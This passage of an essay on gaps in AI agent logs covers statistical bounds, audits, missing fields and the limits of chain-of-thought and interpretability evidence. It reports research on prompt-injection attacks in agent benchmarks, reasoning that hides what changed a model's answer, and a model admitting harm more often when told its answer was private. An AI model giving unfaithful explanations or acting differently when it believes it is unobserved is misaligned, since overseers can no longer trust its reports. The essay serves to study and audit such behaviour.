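In the example, the lost runs contain 1,350 violations under one theory and 100 under another. Both theories predict a log of 900,000 runs with 900 violations, so another year of logs with the same fault would not help to choose between them.

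Engineers could gather evidence from outside the log by staging harmless break-out attempts on a spare machine and counting how many of the records survive. If the harness loses the records of 60 of 100 staged attempts but only 10 of 100 ordinary runs, the company has good reason to distrust its estimate of 1,000.

### Worst-case bounds

Manski (2003), in *Partial Identification of Probability Distributions*, begins by assuming nothing about the missing data. Let $V$ mean that a run contains a violation, and let $L$ be 1 if the log holds the run and 0 if it doesn't. The overall rate is an average of the rates in the two groups, weighted by their size:

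$$P(V) = P(V \mid L{=}1)\,P(L{=}1) + P(V \mid L{=}0)\,P(L{=}0)$$

The company knows everything on the right except $P(V \mid L{=}0)$, the rate among the lost runs, which must lie between 0 and 1. Putting in those two extremes gives the bounds:

$$P(V \mid L{=}1)\,P(L{=}1) \;\le\; P(V) \;\le\; P(V \mid L{=}1)\,P(L{=}1) + P(L{=}0)$$

If 0.1% of the recorded runs are in violation and 10% of all runs are missing, the violation rate across all runs is at least 0.001 × 0.9, or 0.09%, and at most 0.09% + 10%, or 10.09%. For one million runs, that is between 900 and 100,900 violations.

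The interval is always as wide as the share of missing runs, so a company with a billion runs and the same 10% gap would be no better off. The calculation also requires a count of all the runs, perhaps from bills. Without that count, the company can't put any upper limit on the rate.

Even a few missing records matter when violations are rare. To narrow the violation rate to a range 0.01 percentage points wide from records alone, the company could lose the records of at most 100 of its million runs.

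### Narrowing the interval

It is implausible that all 100,000 lost runs were violations, but the company needs a reason for any tighter upper limit. The table compares some of the possibilities.

| What the company adds | Total violations | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 900 to 100,900 | 0.09% to 10.09% |
| Lost runs were at least as bad as recorded ones | 1,000 to 100,900 | 0.10% to 10.09% |
| A random outage lost 90,000 runs; crashes lost 10,000 | 990 to 10,990 | 0.10% to 1.10% |
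| Lost runs were at most ten times as bad as recorded ones | 900 to 1,900 | 0.09% to 0.19% |
| All the losses were completely random | About 1,000 | About 0.10% |
| An audit of 300 random lost runs finds no violations | 900 to about 1,900 | 0.09% to 0.19%, with 95% confidence |

Daly-Grafstein and Gustafson (2023) study how much an analyst gains by assuming only the direction of the bias. Here, assuming that the lost runs were worse barely helps, because it raises only the lower limit. Separating the causes of loss is more useful. *Bounding causal effects with an unknown mixture of informative and non-informative missingness* (Rubinstein, Agniel and colleagues, 2024) covers data in which some gaps are related to the outcome and others are not. If the company can show that an outage unrelated to the agents' behaviour accounts for nine-tenths of the lost runs, it has to assume the worst only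 about the runs that crashed.

Assuming a tenfold limit gives a much narrower interval, but the company would have to justify choosing ten. Stronger assumptions give stronger conclusions that fewer people have reason to believe. Manski calls this trade-off the Law of Decreasing Credibility.

An audit gives the same precision without that assumption. The company picks 300 of the lost runs at random and recovers what it can about them from backups, network logs and the services the agents contacted. If none contains a violation, then by the rule of three, the rate among lost runs is below about 1%, or 1,000 violations. Checking 3,000 runs and finding no violations would lower the limit to about 100.

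In *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes*, Coppock, Gerber and colleagues (2017) trace this approach to survey researchers of the 1930s and 1940s, who followed up a random sample of people who had not replied. In a survey experiment by Coppock and colleagues, 536 of 1,980 people did not report an outcome. Following up 100 of them narrowed the worst-case range from 3.25 points wide to 0.91.

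The follow-up need not recover every run, but each one it misses raises the upper limit on the overall violation rate. If the company recovers only 270 of its 300 runs, it has to allow for violations in the other 30, which raises the limit to about 1.09% before accounting for sampling error.

Coppock and colleagues also have to assume that it doesn't matter whether they measure an outcome in the first round or the second. Re-running a lost case would violate this assumption, since the model might behave well this time even if it misbehaved before. A payment company's records could also show that a refund was correct but not that the agent had lied to the customer about it.

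### Missing fields

A log can include every run but still lack a field that matters. Suppose the coffee shop finds 200 mistaken refunds and wants to know what share followed the Christmas passage with the missing heading. It has the text of the passages for only 120 of the refunds, and 90 of those include the Christmas passage. Any number of the other 80 could also include it, so the share is between 45% (90/200) and 85% (170/200). If the shop had logged no passages, the range would have been 0% to 100%.

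An unlogged field can do more damage to a forecast. Two hypothetical shops use the same model as a refund agent and have the same customers. Neither logs its system prompt, and the second shop's prompt has an extra line telling the agent to approve refunds without checking the date when more than 50 customers are waiting for staff. In March the queue never reaches 50, and each agent wrongly refunds 20 of 1,000 late returns. In April each agent handles another 1,000 late returns, but a delivery problem keeps the queue above 50 for half of them. The first agent again makes about 20 mistakes. The second makes about 10 in the quiet half, but in the busy half it approves 90% of late returns, which adds 450 mistakes for a total of about 460. Because the two March logs are identical, nobody could have forecast this difference from them.

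Liu and Lu (2026, *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*) found a small real case of this in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps for testing agents. They reconstructed one failed run in two ways, and the printed outputs, database and test results all matched. They then ran the same extra program on both reconstructions. The program logged out and tried to use an earlier login token. The token still worked in one reconstruction, where the program created a playlist, but the app rejected the token in the other.

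The original run logged in 20 times but printed only the first token. Two reconstructions matched that printed record. In one, every login produced the same token, so logging out also cancelled the printed one. In the other, all 20 tokens were different.

Comparing restored copies with each other may not reveal a gap in the records. In *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) saved 24 states of a test environment in which tool calls sometimes failed at random. They restored each state five times, and the five copies always agreed with each other. But when 5% of tool calls failed, the copies behaved differently from the original run in nine of the 24 states. When 20% failed, the copies differed from the original in 20 of the 24.

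The saved states omitted the position in the random number sequence that determined which calls failed. Restoring that position removed every difference. The experiment used no language model, and the final scores matched throughout, so it doesn't establish how often such an omission would change an agent's behaviour. It does show that agreement between copies is weak evidence that a record is complete.

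### How a harmless feature can look like the trigger

Missing fields also lead investigators to wrong causes. Suppose the shop's Madrid server has faulty search software, and customers' location affects both their language and which server they reach. The log shows wrong answers in 8.2% of Spanish conversations and 1.9% of English ones but doesn't record the server, so an engineer might wrongly conclude that the model handles Spanish badly.

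| Language | Madrid server | Other servers | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 80 wrong of 800 (10%) | 2 wrong of 200 (1%) | 82 wrong of 1,000 (8.2%) |
| English | 90 wrong of 900 (10%) | 81 wrong of 8,100 (1%) | 171 wrong of 9,000 (1.9%) |

Language makes no difference on any one server, so customers in Madrid would keep getting wrong answers even if the shop bought a better Spanish model. A larger log would only make the engineer more confident in the wrong conclusion.

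Pakhomov and Nijkamp came close to a similar error when they studied ActBench, a collection of 24,000 agent runs with planted attacks. ActBench's designers had put the attack in a reply from an outside service in 84.6% of the tasks that the researchers could classify, so the fact that such replies carried the malicious text in 84.9% of successful attacks doesn't show that they are especially dangerous. After adjustment for the type of attack and behaviour, the odds of success were 1.15 times as high for service replies, with an interval from 0.63 to 2.02, so there may be no difference. Gaps in the records further complicated the comparison, because the researchers could find the moment when the agent first encountered the attack in 97% of the service cases but only 69% of the others.

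### What a complete record still leaves out

Even if the company has every run and every field, the record contains only the situations that arose. Two models could act identically in all of them and differ in the next one because of something they learned in training that no field describes. Off-policy evaluation can't supply the missing situations, because it works by reweighting recorded ones.

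The record also covers only the model's inputs and outputs. The chain of thought seems to fill that gap and is useful evidence. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) finds that monitoring it for misbehaviour can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, adds that this advantage may be fragile if training methods change or models keep growing.

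Detecting misbehaviour, however, is easier than proving what caused a decision. A monitor can raise an alarm if a model writes that it will steal a password. But when a model writes that it granted a refund because the shop allows refunds for 60 days, an investigator must rule out other causes before accepting that explanation.

*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes a typical failure. Researchers add a misleading hint to a question, and the model changes its answer to match. Its reasoning stays almost the same and never mentions the hint, so someone reading the transcript would find a plausible argument and no sign of what changed the answer.

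This also happens without planted hints. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes a prompt that asked the model Qwen3-8B to pick two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model always picked *Phineas and Ferb*, which was first on the list, and explained the choice in its reasoning by the show's popularity. When the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, the model picked it in only four of 30 responses. This is one example, and the researchers did not measure how common such cases are.

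Tafveez (2026), in *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*, measured the mismatch in a narrower setting. Four models had to decide whether to inspect safety evidence before launching a product, and to explain the decision in a few sentences. Tafveez took cases where a model had skipped the inspection and changed one detail at a time:

- Describing the evidence as a named report to search for, instead of scattered background records, reversed 48–80% of the decisions, depending on the model. The explanations mentioned the change only 20–68% of the time.
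- Raising the stated probability of a problem to 70% reversed 30% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's decisions, although it mentioned the probability in at least 92% of its explanations.

Tafveez chose cases where a change could plausibly matter, so the percentages do not apply to decisions in general. The explanations were short justifications, which may be less reliable than a long chain of thought.

A model's written reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it to do the task, according to research summarised in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026). A model that solves a hard problem in 40 written steps probably depends on most of them. Deciding on a refund takes little reasoning, so the agent's line about 60 days is a good lead for an investigator but not proof.

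Questioning the model afterwards has similar limits. Anthropic had to correct its account of what its models believed, and it also found that their answers depended on how it asked. Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers normally and in 27% when told that the answer was a private note.

Recording the model's internal activity does not yet solve the problem either. Karvonen and colleagues gave an AI predictor three kinds of tool for reading that activity and asked it whether specific edits to a prompt would change a model's behaviour. None of the tools made the predictor more accurate than it was with the transcript alone. The tools often detected both the relevant feature and the behaviour, but almost never a causal link between them. Better tools might extract more from the same data.

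### More logging or more experiments?

Engineers have a reasonable case for solving these problems with more logging. A field recording the server would have exposed the fault in Madrid, and a copy of the system prompt would have revealed the rule about queues. Records are also the only way to find out how often something happened, since experiments on a model cannot show, for example, how many customers' addresses it disclosed last March.

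Nobody can list every relevant field in advance, and people and models are poor at finding causes by reading logs. *DoVer* (2025) reports that leading language models, given the log of a failed run, had identified the step responsible less than 10% of the time. Refinements raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 6% to 24%. Some of the remaining errors may occur because a failure often has no single responsible step.

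Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that anyone who blames an agent's behaviour on something in its history should test the claim by re-running the agent from the same state with only the suspected cause changed. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) automates a version of this by repeating one step of a run many times and measuring how the outcomes shift.

An experiment can settle the question about Spanish even if nobody discovers the server fault. The shop translates 1,000 Spanish conversations into English, runs both versions through the same system, and finds the same error rate for both. Such tests can be inexpensive. A full investigation with Karvonen and colleagues' software, which makes 5 to 15 edits to a prompt, costs about $1–2.

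The argument for experiments is clearly stronger for questions about causes, but experiments can't replace the log, because the investigator needs the recorded input and state to run them. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) notes that irreversible actions, outside systems and cost may also rule them out. Even when experiments are possible, they test only the causes that somebody thought of. Anthropic had the transcripts, the models and its own training data, but still could not find a single root cause for Mythos 5's biased reasoning.
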